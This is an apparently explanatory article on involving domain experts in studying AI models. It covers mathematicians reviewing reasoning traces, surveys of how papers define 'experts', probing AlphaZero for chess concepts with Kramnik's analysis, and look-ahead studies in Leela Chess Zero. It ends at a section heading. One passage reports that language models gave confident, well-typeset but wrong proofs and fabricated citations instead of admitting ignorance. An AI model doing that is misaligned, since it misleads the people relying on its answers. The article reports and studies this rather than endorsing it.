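# Involving domain experts alongside machine learning practitioners in understanding model behaviour

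## What does it mean to study a model together with domain experts?

People who build or analyse artificial intelligence (AI) models do most of the research on them. Some of this research also involves experts in the field where a model is used, such as chess grandmasters for a chess program, mathematicians for a program that attempts proofs, or physicians for one that reads scans. These experts help to establish what the model does and where it goes wrong.

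For example, OpenAI gave the research organisation Epoch AI 29 attempts by its model o3-mini-high at problems from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. Thirteen attempts ended in the correct answer. *Beyond benchmark scores* (Ho, Denain and Glazer, 2025) reports what fourteen mathematicians found when they read the attempts in full, including details that the count of correct answers doesn't show. On a problem about partitions (the ways of writing a whole number as a sum), the model was one summation short of the answer. On another, it tried a handful of ideas and then made no further progress. Some of the successes looked worse on inspection. In one, the model guessed a general rule and used it to get the right number without trying to prove it.

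Like most current AI models, o3-mini-high is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers automatically, changing them little by little until the network's outputs on example data are close to the desired ones. The trained network converts an input, such as a chess position or a sentence, into numbers and transforms them layer by layer until the last layer produces an output. The numbers at the layers in between are called activations. They hold the information from which the network computes its output, but they are unlabelled, so even the people who trained the network cannot tell what they mean just by looking at them.

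A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question by producing text piece by piece. Many recent models write a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer, and the fourteen mathematicians were reading these traces.

Model behaviour means what a model outputs across many inputs and the internal processing that produces those outputs. A machine learning practitioner is someone who builds, trains or analyses models. A domain expert is someone with recognised knowledge of the field a model applies to, who need not know how models are built.

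### Scores and what they leave out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Each answer earns a score, say 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the average is the model's overall score. In the FrontierMath benchmark, for example, problems have short final answers, typically a number, and only the final answer counts, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. This makes scoring easy and repeatable, but a lucky guess earns the same mark as a full derivation.

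*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) discusses the problem with such averages. Its main example is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A breakdown of its errors showed that it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The average also depends on who is in the test set. If the test set had only light-skinned faces, the same program's accuracy would be much higher.

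Two of their other cases come closer to showing what domain experts can contribute. An image classifier that was excellent at recognising ships and horses relied on backgrounds and on watermarks naming the picture's source. Such cues are called shortcuts because they predict the right answer in the data but are not reasons an expert would accept. In breast cancer screening, an AI system did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had caught, and its developers could not easily explain why. A hospital choosing between the system and its radiologists would want to know about those missed cancers, which the overall score does not reveal.

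Burnell and colleagues ask researchers to break results down by the features of a problem that might affect performance, and to design benchmarks that vary those features systematically. They want researchers to publish the result on every test item, along with information about the item. An analysis they cite found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. They concede that annotating items is laborious and that small slices of data can show patterns by chance. They also say that deciding which features matter takes "time, thought, and expertise".

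Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, a study for which it was paid, argues for close reading on the grounds that qualitative work can pick up signs of a new capability before headline numbers change and can suggest what the next benchmark should test.

The phrase "involving domain experts alongside ML [machine learning] practitioners in understanding model behaviour" comes from *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, by Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023). In part of their study, experts questioned the language model GPT-4 freely, and they wrote that a "burgeoning literature" of this kind had inspired that part. They cited two works, which are little evidence of a burgeoning literature, and only the first aimed to understand a model. McGrath and colleagues (2022) studied the chess knowledge in the program AlphaZero. Davies and colleagues (2021) wanted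 to understand mathematics, and used machine learning to guide mathematicians towards new theorems.

Collins and colleagues also presented their expert sessions as a response to a call from Burnell and colleagues to engage scholars outside machine learning. That reading is generous, because Burnell and colleagues ask for fuller reporting in their *Science* article and never explicitly ask for outside scholars. But the inference is fair, because if a useful breakdown depends on knowing which differences between cancers or between theorems are important, people who know cancers and theorems have to be involved somewhere.

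### What the experts do

Experts contribute to these studies in five ways, and one study may use several of them.

First, domain experts supply the concepts to look for. A concept here is a unit of domain knowledge, such as king safety in chess, which is roughly how well a king is protected from attack. A network's activations carry no labels, so a practitioner testing whether the network represents king safety needs chess knowledge to define it and to identify positions in which it is high or low. McGrath and colleagues searched AlphaZero for such human concepts.

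Experts also choose or invent the test cases. In *First Proof* (2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and nine colleagues released ten questions that had come up in their own mathematical work. They knew the answers but had not shared the questions publicly before, so the solutions were unlikely to be in a model's training text. The project has continued in batches of ten, and *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes the contributors as working mathematicians from a wide range of fields. It takes an active researcher to produce such a question, because it has to be new, hard and answerable. Experts still make mistakes, however. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, but an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

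Experts can also interpret a model's behaviour, as the fourteen mathematicians did with the traces of o3-mini-high. Similarly, the mathematician who posed each First Proof question wrote a postmortem on how the models had handled it. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) sorts these postmortems into types of failure, including fabricated citations, and emphasises that the models produced long, well-typeset proofs that were wrong in substance instead of admitting ignorance. A reader who didn't know the mathematics could easily have taken these proofs for correct. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, told Nature that the unsolved problems in the second batch were not clearly harder than the others, but tended to be further from anything in the existing literature, in subject or in the ideas a proof needed. Her remark is an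 expert's impression, not a measurement, but someone outside the field would not have reached it from a table of solved and unsolved problems.

Domain experts can also help interpret a model's internals. A practitioner may isolate a recurring pattern in the activations and collect the inputs that trigger it, but it may take a biologist or a chess player to see what those inputs have in common.

Fourth, domain experts can judge quality where no automatic rule can. A proof in ordinary mathematical prose is good if mathematicians accept it, and a correct proof can still be of little use to the person who asked for it. Collins and colleagues therefore had participants, from undergraduates to mathematics professors, rate each language model response for both correctness and helpfulness, on scales from 0 to 6.

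Finally, experts can learn from the model. *The AI Research Assistant* (2026) describes work by Davies and colleagues in which machine learning systems found patterns in knot theory (the mathematics of tangled closed loops) that guided mathematicians to prove new theorems. Similarly, one person in an interview study had a model that predicted surgeons' future performance, and wanted it more for what it might show about the causes of good surgery than for its predictions. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) use this example to illustrate a need they call learning about a domain, which they found in 10 of the 58 papers they examined.

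### Who counts as an expert

The definition of a domain expert above includes the word "recognised". In practice, researchers decide whom to recognise as experts in their own study, and the labels they use can change. In their 2023 preprint, Collins and colleagues had "three expert mathematicians" question GPT-4. In the journal version, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2024) described the three as two leading mathematicians and a computer scientist with expertise in formal mathematics, which means mathematics written so that a computer can check it. The sessions were the same, but a reader might weigh a computer scientist's verdict on a language model differently from a pure mathematician's.

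In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) examined how machine learning papers use the word "expert". They searched dblp, a bibliography of over six million computer science publications, for titles with phrases such as "domain expert" and "human expert", and kept the 112 papers that described developing a machine learning system. For each paper, they recorded the basis for calling someone an expert, the stage at which the expert took part, and the expert's role. The two reviewers divided the papers between them, with both coding a tenth of the set, and met to settle ambiguities.

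Fifty-one of the 112 papers did not say what made someone an expert, beyond calling them an expert in their field. For 29 papers, the reviewers could not infer a criterion either. The criteria they could infer were sometimes surprising. For example, the "experts in biology" who evaluated one system were three graduate students and an undergraduate. When papers stated or implied a criterion, it was usually a profession (31 cases) or a degree or certificate (30), and less often experience on the job (20).

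The experts mostly had narrow roles. In 37 cases they supplied data for training or testing, such as labels, and in 32 they explained or checked facts. They helped design the system in four cases, and in four they had a say in what problem it should solve. Only 18 papers involved experts at more than one stage. Díaz and Smith object that this treats an expert as a textbook to consult and loses the knowledge that experts can't write down. They recommend that researchers at least state what qualifies their experts and what they want from them.

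The review has limits, some of which it acknowledges. It covers only papers in English and searches only their titles, so it misses studies that rely on experts but don't mention them in the title. Its papers are also about building systems, whereas McGrath and colleagues were trying to understand an existing one, so its figures don't cover how often studies like theirs define their experts. Still, one would expect papers with "expert" in the title to be more careful about the term than most, and nearly half of these were not careful at all.

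Díaz and Smith ask for better descriptions of expertise. Suresh and colleagues offer a vocabulary for these descriptions in their work on interpretability, the attempt to make a model's workings understandable to people. They classify people's knowledge by its kind and the context in which it applies, whereas earlier work tended to place people on a scale from novice to expert or sort them by job. Formal knowledge is theory learned from textbooks and long study. Instrumental knowledge is skill in applying that theory, usually with tools, and comes from practice. Personal knowledge comes from a person's own experience and is difficult to write down. Each kind can concern machine learning, the data domain (the field the model's data comes from) or the milieu (the physical and social surroundings in which people use the model).

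The table gives examples for each combination, along with the number of papers that mentioned people with that combination. Suresh and colleagues counted these among 58 papers on interpretability, and at least two of the researchers coded each paper.

| Context | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of model design and training (15) | Familiarity with toolkits and ready-made models (23) | Tricks of the trade, such as which settings to try (2) |
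| Data domain | Theories of the field, such as symptoms and treatments or case law (19) | Experience with related technology, such as medical devices (17) | Memories of similar events (12) |
| Milieu | Theories of society, such as accounts of discriminatory lending (4) | Familiarity with everyday AI systems, such as virtual assistants (10) | Values, attitudes and cultural knowledge (13) |

One person can occupy several cells. The third expert in Collins and colleagues' paper has formal knowledge of mathematics and may also know a good deal about machine learning. That description is more informative than either of the labels used in the paper's two versions. Knowledge can also carry over from one cell to another. Physicians in an earlier study wanted a primer on AI, but they already knew from working with other clinical technology that a model's output would not be perfect, and they could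 list cases to test it on.

Suresh and colleagues distinguish what people know from what they need. For example, a nurse or a patient with no knowledge of machine learning may be the one who notices a model's error, though the literature mostly treats finding and fixing errors as a job for developers.

A comparison described in Díaz and Smith's review shows that the distinction between formal and personal knowledge matters in practice. Patton and colleagues (2019) had two groups label Twitter posts for content that might predict offline violence: community members, and social work graduate students whom community members had trained for the task. The community members picked up details of gang interactions that the students missed. A study that recruited experts by degree alone would have had only the students, though it is unclear how much the missed details would have changed a model trained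 on the labels.

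## How can one tell whether a model has learned what experts know?

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself, and it plays all three at a superhuman level. Researchers at DeepMind, which built it, and at Google Brain studied whether it had learned the ideas that human players use. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, appeared as a long preprint in 2021 and as a shorter journal article in 2022. The researchers looked for chess concepts in the network's activations and, separately, had Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author and the world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, examine its games.

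### Why a self-taught player is a good test

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes a chess position, predicts the game's result, and outputs a probability for each possible move. A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses these outputs to explore likely continuations before it picks a move.

The search usually finds better moves than the network would on its own, so the network can improve by learning from the search. The network starts out random and plays badly at first. It plays against itself, using the search to run 800 simulations for each move. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to those from the search and its predicted result is closer to the actual one. The adjusted network plays the next games slightly better, and the cycle repeats. McGrath and colleagues ran this cycle for a million training steps and saved copies of the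 network, called checkpoints, along the way.

This loop uses no human games. Earlier researchers had found human concepts inside networks, such as a unit in an image classifier that responds to snow, but those networks had learned from data that people made and often labelled, so the concepts could have come from the data. AlphaZero had no such data, so any human concept in its activations must have come from the game itself. McGrath and colleagues add that if human concepts turn up in a network trained this way, they will probably turn up in others.

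How strong the evidence is depends on the concept. Any competent chess player has to work out whether its king is in check, because the rules depend on it, so finding that concept in a model's activations is weak evidence of human-like knowledge. Finding king safety there would be stronger evidence, because the rules don't mention it.

### Turning chess knowledge into numbers

One has to state a concept precisely before looking for it in a network. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that takes a board position and returns a number. The simplest return 1 or 0. For example, the function for the bishop pair returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Others return a score, such as how mobile one side's pieces are compared with the other's.

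Most of the complex concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers wrote explicit rules for evaluating positions. These rules score material (the value of the pieces on the board), mobility, threats, king safety and other features separately. King safety, for example, depends on how many enemy pieces attack the squares around the king, what kind of pieces they are, and how well pawns shelter the king. The researchers took 93 concepts from Stockfish, many of which apply the same idea to a different side or phase of the game. They also programmed 116 of their own, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once.

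They then drew 100,000 random games from ChessBase, an archive of human games, and computed the concepts and AlphaZero's activations for every position. After removing duplicates, they trained the probe for each scored concept on 100,000 positions and tested it on another 30,000. Rare yes-or-no concepts had smaller training sets, though never below about 50,000 positions. AlphaZero never trained on any of these positions. The set stayed fixed, so a change in score between checkpoints had to come from a change in the network.

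### Reading a concept from the activations

The main part of AlphaZero's network has 20 layers, and each produces 16,384 activations, 256 for each square of the board. A linear probe tries to predict the value of a concept from the activations of one layer, using nothing more than a weighted sum:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the activations, the w's are weights, and b is a constant. Training the probe means finding the weights that make the following quantity as small as possible, while the network itself stays as it is:

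average of (g(z) − c(z))² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The first term is the squared difference between the probe's prediction and the true value of the concept, c(z). The second is a penalty on the size of the weights (a similar penalty applies to b). A weight stays above or below zero only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, so most weights end up at exactly zero. The probe is called sparse because it therefore relies on a small fraction of the activations. The researchers chose λ, the strength of the penalty, by testing a few values on held-out positions.

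The penalty is there partly because a probe with 16,384 free weights could fit chance patterns in its training positions. A more basic reason to keep a probe simple is that a powerful one might learn to compute king safety by itself from the positions of the pieces, and its success would then reveal nothing about AlphaZero.

For scored concepts, the measure of success is r², the share of the variation in the concept that the probe accounts for:

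r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

Suppose four test positions have king-safety values of −2, 0, 0 and 2, and the probe predicts −1, 0, 1 and 2. The squared errors are 1, 0, 1 and 0, which add up to 2. The true values average 0, so their squared distances from the average are 4, 0, 0 and 4, which add up to 8. That gives r² = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0.

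For yes-or-no concepts, the probe outputs a probability, and the score is twice the accuracy minus one. The researchers balanced these test sets so that half the answers were yes. Guessing therefore gives 50% accuracy and a score of 0, while 90% accuracy gives 0.8.

These scores have to be compared with something, and *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) lists several works that call for random baselines or control tasks in probing. The preprint has two controls. In one, the researchers trained the same probe on the raw input, a bare description of the board, to find out what the network's layers add. In the other, they trained the probe to predict a random number assigned to each position. Success would have meant that the method could find anything at all, but the score was zero everywhere. In the journal version, McGrath and colleagues also use the untrained network as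 a baseline, since even random layers spread the input over many more numbers, which might make probing easier.

A network's layers can't create information about a position that was missing from the input, but they can rearrange what is there until a weighted sum is enough to read it. McGrath and colleagues give the analogy of an encrypted photograph, which contains the same information as the original but is useless to someone looking at it.

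### What the probes found

The researchers trained a separate probe for every combination of concept, layer and checkpoint, and plotted the scores in "what-when-where plots", which show what the concept is, when in training it appears and where in the network. In many of the plots, scores stay low until around 32,000 training steps. Then they climb quickly, rising through the early layers and levelling off by about the tenth. A second training run from a different random start gave similar results.

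Stockfish's total score, its overall evaluation of which side stands better, is one of the most complex concepts in the set. The probe recovered it with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 steps onwards. The probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move. Because this requires considering a move not yet played, the researchers conclude that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, without the search.

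By contrast, scores for threats and for the difference in piece counts peak in an early layer of the trained network and then fall sharply. Later layers may use this information and then discard it, or they may store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

Some concepts never scored well, and many of these involved pawns. One was the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as their own bishop, which human players care about because such pawns get in the bishop's way. These low scores don't show that AlphaZero is ignorant about pawns. There are more pawns than other pieces on most boards, so a probe may need many weights to keep track of them, which the penalty discourages. A weighted sum may also be the wrong kind of probe. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes research on language in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical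 structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks a concept than a high score is that it has one.

The probes' mistakes were informative too. McGrath and colleagues examined the test positions where the prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off, roughly the worst one in 2,000. In all 12 of those where the probe's prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, White could capture Black's queen. The researchers attribute this to how the two programs search. Stockfish automatically searches deeper when pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture. McGrath and colleagues say this was the first combination of concept, layer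 and checkpoint they tried, which makes it less likely that they cherry-picked the example.

They also predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from human concepts. When they used only piece counts, the weight on each piece approached the value that beginners learn (3 pawns for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen) by about 128,000 training steps. When they used Stockfish's broader concepts, material was the best predictor early in training, and king safety, mobility and threats did not become important until about 32,000 steps.

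AlphaZero's choice of openings developed differently from that of human players, as a comparison with five centuries of human games shows. Early recorded players nearly always began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and later generations broadened their choices, whereas AlphaZero started with all 20 first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. Its preferences also varied between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two good replies, one of which is the Berlin defence that Kramnik made popular at the top level. Two of the four runs gave the Berlin a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave it less than 8%. Experts today consider the replies about equally good, so neither preference is a mistake, but studying a single run would have given a misleading idea of how AlphaZero evaluates the Berlin.

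### What Kramnik saw in the games

The probes could only find concepts that someone had already programmed, whereas Kramnik could describe any difference he noticed between versions of AlphaZero. The researchers had checkpoints play each other in three pairings (16,000 training steps against 32,000, 32,000 against 64,000, and 64,000 against 128,000) and gave him 100 games from each. He described the differences before seeing any of the quantitative results, so they could not have influenced him.

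In his view, the 16,000-step version valued pieces only crudely and went into exchanges that lost material, which the 32,000-step version exploited. The main difference between the 32,000-step and 64,000-step versions was king safety. The earlier version underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own, though he also found the later version somewhat stronger in everything. The 128,000-step version was better still at telling which attacks would work. It sometimes accepted a piece that its opponent had sacrificed for an attack, defended well and won with the extra material. He saw a smaller difference between the last two versions in positional play and endgames.

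This order, material first and king safety later, matches the order in which the concepts became good predictors of AlphaZero's evaluation. The two methods have little in common, so their agreement counts in favour of both. But the match is less impressive because the order is unsurprising. Human beginners also learn about material first, as McGrath and colleagues point out, and a chess coach might have guessed the sequence without reading any of the games. Also, only one grandmaster read the games, so nobody knows whether a second would have picked out the same themes.

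In the journal version of the paper, the 32,000-step model won all 100 games against its predecessor, and the 64,000-step model won 79, drew 20 and lost one. McGrath and colleagues report 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses for the last pairing, only 80 games in total, so there is presumably a misprint. With results this lopsided, Kramnik almost certainly knew which model was stronger, and it is easier to find weaknesses in a player one has just watched lose.

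### Did tactical skill come first?

Kramnik also remarked that AlphaZero seemed to learn tactical skills before positional ones. Tactics are short forcing sequences that win material or end in checkmate. Positional play aims for advantages that may not matter until many moves later. McGrath and colleagues suggest that early in training, the network spreads its probabilities over many moves, so the search is also spread out and can't look far ahead. As the network learns to give bad moves low probability, the search gets deeper and positional play becomes possible.

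The preprint includes a test of the remark. Kramnik chose ten aggressive, tactical openings, such as the Najdorf Sicilian and the King's Indian Defence, and ten quiet, positional ones, such as the Berlin and the Queen's Gambit Declined. All of them give the two sides equal chances. The checkpoints played 100 games from each opening, at about a second per move.

The researchers summarised the results as differences in Elo, the rating system that chess players use. With a draw counting as half a point, a player's average score S corresponds to a rating advantage of

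D = 400 × log₁₀(S / (1 − S))

In the tactical openings, the 64,000-step version won 82.3% of its games against the 32,000-step version and drew 13.6%. Counting each draw as half a win, its average score was 0.823 + 0.068 = 0.891. This corresponds to a rating advantage of 400 × log₁₀(0.891 / 0.109), or about 365 points.

The table shows all four results. The last column, which is not in the preprint, gives the later version's share of wins in the games that were not drawn.

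| Pairing | Openings | Won by later version | Drawn | Lost | Elo difference | Share of decisive games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 v 64,000 | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 | 95% |
| 32,000 v 64,000 | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 | 98% |
| 64,000 v 128,000 | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 | 81% |
| 64,000 v 128,000 | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 | 91% |

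Kramnik's remark that tactical skill comes first would have been confirmed if the tactical openings had shown most of their improvement early and the positional openings had caught up later. The gain from 32,000 to 64,000 steps would have been much larger in the tactical openings, and the gain from 64,000 to 128,000 steps would have been as large or larger in the positional ones.

The tactical gain was instead slightly larger both times, by 22 points and then by 29, with no sign of the positional openings catching up. The first gap is within the range of chance. Its standard error would be about 18 points even if all the games were independent, and games that share one of ten openings are not fully independent.

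Quiet openings also lead to more draws, which pull the average score towards one half and make the stronger player's advantage look smaller for reasons that may have nothing to do with skill. Without the draws, the later version did better in the positional openings than in the tactical ones, in both pairings. The opening also determines only how a game begins, and a quiet one can still lead to a tactical fight.

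McGrath and colleagues call the difference marginal and describe it as circumstantial evidence with other possible explanations, and they leave the test out of the main text of the journal version. Even "circumstantial evidence" seems generous, because the result would look much the same if both skills had developed together. Kramnik may still be right. He saw little positional difference between the last two versions, which fits his remark only if most positional skill developed after 128,000 steps, where the test stopped. A better test would give every checkpoint the same tactical and positional problems, with answers that strong players agree on, and compare when each set of scores levels off.

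### From presence to use

A high probe score shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but not that the network uses that information to choose a move. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) makes this criticism of probing research in general, and suggests making probes resemble the model's own components so that they at least measure what the model could use.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation, and that a probe may have found something that merely tends to accompany the human concept. The usual way to check is to change the concept and observe what happens, but chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. For example, if a queen is under attack and also shields its king from check, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check, so two concepts change at once. Researchers could alter the activations directly, but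 this might put the network into a state that no real position produces, where its output means little.

The concepts being tested may also differ from the ones experts use. Stockfish's king safety is a formula that programmers wrote so that a computer could evaluate it quickly, and McGrath and colleagues say that no grandmaster's assessment of a position is equivalent to Stockfish's. A low score could therefore mean that the network lacks the concept or that it weighs the concept differently from Stockfish. For example, the scores for Stockfish's material evaluation fall in the later layers after about 100,000 steps, while AlphaZero is still improving, and the researchers take this as a sign that AlphaZero values material differently. If so, a probe for Stockfish's concept can score worse because the network has become a better player.

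Probing for known concepts also misses concepts nobody has thought of. McGrath and colleagues tried splitting the activations into recurring patterns without specifying any concepts, but couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers. Later researchers pursued the same aim with sparse autoencoders. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* treats the reliance on human concepts as a bias and reports an attempt to teach grandmasters some of AlphaZero's own concepts.

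Researchers have since gone further in testing whether a network uses the knowledge it has learned, mostly with Leela Chess Zero, an engine based on the same design as AlphaZero. The version they studied is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads move information between squares. Researchers can therefore alter what the network stores about one square and leave the rest alone.

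Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether Leela's network considers future moves when it runs without search. They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. For each puzzle they made a second version with a small change, such as an extra pawn, that had a large effect on Leela's choice of move but little effect on the weaker network's. They then used a technique called activation patching, in which they ran Leela on the original position and, partway through, replaced the activations for one square with those from the altered position. If Leela's choice of move depends on those activations, its probability for the correct move should fall.

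The square where the player's next piece would land after the opponent's reply mattered unusually often. Patching it in the tenth layer lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which is enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the squares with no obvious role averaged only 0.55. The researchers also found an attention head that carries information from that future square back to the square of the immediate move. Setting a single number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, was enough to take a probability from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of puzzles.

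They also trained a probe modelled on that attention head, much as *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* recommends. It predicted the player's next move after the reply with 92% accuracy, against 15% for the same probe on an untrained network. The patching results make this score more convincing because they show that interfering with the same information changes the output.

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely, so their results don't show how often Leela relies on it in ordinary positions. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) points out that patching results can also depend on how researchers alter the position and what they substitute, so it used six kinds of intervention on a chess model.

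*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer sequences. Patching the squares of moves up to seven ahead (counting both players' moves) affected Leela's choice, though the effect varied a great deal with the type of position. Probes could also recover information about the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies gave no conclusive evidence that the network used it. Someone using only probes would have concluded that the network plans around its opponent's moves.

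Look-ahead is a procedure, however, and Kramnik was talking about concepts such as king safety. Causal work on such concepts is more recent. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), Litman reports switching off parts of a small chess network called Maia-3 and finding an attention head that suppresses "aimless" knight moves. Recognising a move as aimless takes some chess judgement.

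*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) comes closest to testing king safety. It applies Leela's final output stage to its intermediate layers to find out which move the network would have played if it had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer produced the winning move but the final output was a different one. Most of these winning moves began or belonged to a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the balance between concepts changed, as the late layers increasingly favoured safe play over aggression.

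To check that this shift was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations to counteract the preference for safety, and the network then found the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles. Changing what the network represents about safety changed the moves it chose, which is the kind of evidence McGrath and colleagues lacked. But caution was the wrong policy in these puzzles, so the result doesn't show what the same change would do in positions where caution is right.

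The result also suggests a limit on what an expert can learn from games alone. In almost half of these puzzles, the winning line ends in checkmate. A grandmaster who read the games would see that the network didn't play these mates and reasonably assume that it hadn't found them. When Kramnik wrote that the 32,000-step version of AlphaZero underestimated attacks, he was describing its moves, and the same moves could come from a network that identified the attack in one layer and suppressed it in another.

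## Can experts learn from a model something they did not know?

The probes and Kramnik's reading of the games both relied on ideas that people already had, so neither was likely to reveal much that was new to chess players. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that players lack. They extracted concepts from its activations without specifying any in advance, and tried to teach some to four grandmasters. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, was published in 2025. Five of the six authors had also worked on the earlier AlphaZero study.

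### Knowledge that only the machine has

Schut and colleagues write H for human knowledge and M for machine knowledge. King safety is in both, since players use it and a probe can find it in AlphaZero. Some knowledge is only in H, and the study is about knowledge that is only in M. Its example is the 37th move that AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators, and people still discuss it.

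A program can also be superhuman just because it calculates more positions than a person can, an advantage no teacher could pass on. Schut and colleagues exclude that case. Their definition of superhuman knowledge covers both knowledge that people lack and new ways of reasoning with knowledge people already have. This definition is fairly easy to meet, because an unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas qualifies.

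### From lines of play to a concept

The method starts from the sequences of moves, or lines, that AlphaZero's search explores. If AlphaZero's choices among these lines share a reason, something in its activations should distinguish the chosen lines from the weaker ones.

The researchers looked for positions that were likely to involve something advanced. They took two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker, and kept positions in which the two networks chose different moves. For each position, they compared the chosen line with lines from the same search that AlphaZero had rated lower or explored less. They ignored pairs of lines that were about equally good, because the choice between them might be arbitrary.

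They represent a concept as a list of weights v, one for each activation in a layer, much like the weights of a linear probe. They look for the weights that make

|v₁| + |v₂| + …

as small as possible, on the condition that at every step of the line

v₁z₁⁺ + v₂z₂⁺ + … ≥ v₁z₁⁻ + v₂z₂⁻ + …

Here z⁺ is the activations in the chosen line and z⁻ is those at the same step of the weaker line. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the chosen line at every step. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the condition as written, so the researchers presumably required some margin. Keeping the weights small leaves most of them at zero, as the penalty did in the earlier probes.

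Suppose a layer has three activations. At one step they are (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (4, 3, 1) in the weaker one. At the next step they are (6, 4, 2) in the chosen line and (3, 2, 2) in the weaker one. Only the second activation is higher in the chosen line at both steps, so it gets all the weight. The first is lower at one step and higher at the other, and the third is the same in both lines at each step.

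A real layer has thousands of activations, so many lists of weights would satisfy a few conditions by luck. The researchers therefore add conditions by also comparing the chosen line with weaker lines that branch off from it later. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality.

Schut and colleagues searched two late layers of AlphaZero, because its own games produce more varied activations there than grandmasters' games do. Activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions in one layer and 6,771 in the other, compared with 7,857 and 6,544 for grandmasters' games. Schut and colleagues treat this as evidence that machine-only knowledge exists. But the gaps are only about 5% and 3%, and a game can be unusual without containing an idea that a grandmaster would not understand.

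### Two filters

Many of the resulting concepts were useless for teaching because they applied to only one position or because players already knew them. The researchers used two filters to remove these.

The first filter tests whether a concept can be taught to a student, which is an earlier version of AlphaZero. The researchers collect positions, called prototypes, in which the concept explains AlphaZero's choice of line. The student must be able to play chess but not have learned the concept, so they use the latest checkpoint that agrees with the final network's preferred move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They train this student to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and test it on the rest. The requirement that the student has not already learned the concept removed 97.6% of the concepts.

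The training worked well for the concepts shown in the paper. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student played the remaining ones as well as a version of AlphaZero that had trained by self-play for 10,000 to 250,000 steps. A control student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

The second filter is for novelty. The researchers try to rebuild each concept's list of weights from patterns in the activations that AlphaZero's games produce, and then from patterns in those that human games produce. They keep a concept only if AlphaZero's games give the smaller error no matter how many patterns the researchers use. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The two filters' percentages imply that about 24 of every 1,000 initial concepts would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

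"Novel" here means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. The filter would therefore count an idea as novel even if players already know it but rarely get to use it, or avoid it because it is hard to play well under time pressure.

### Teaching the grandmasters

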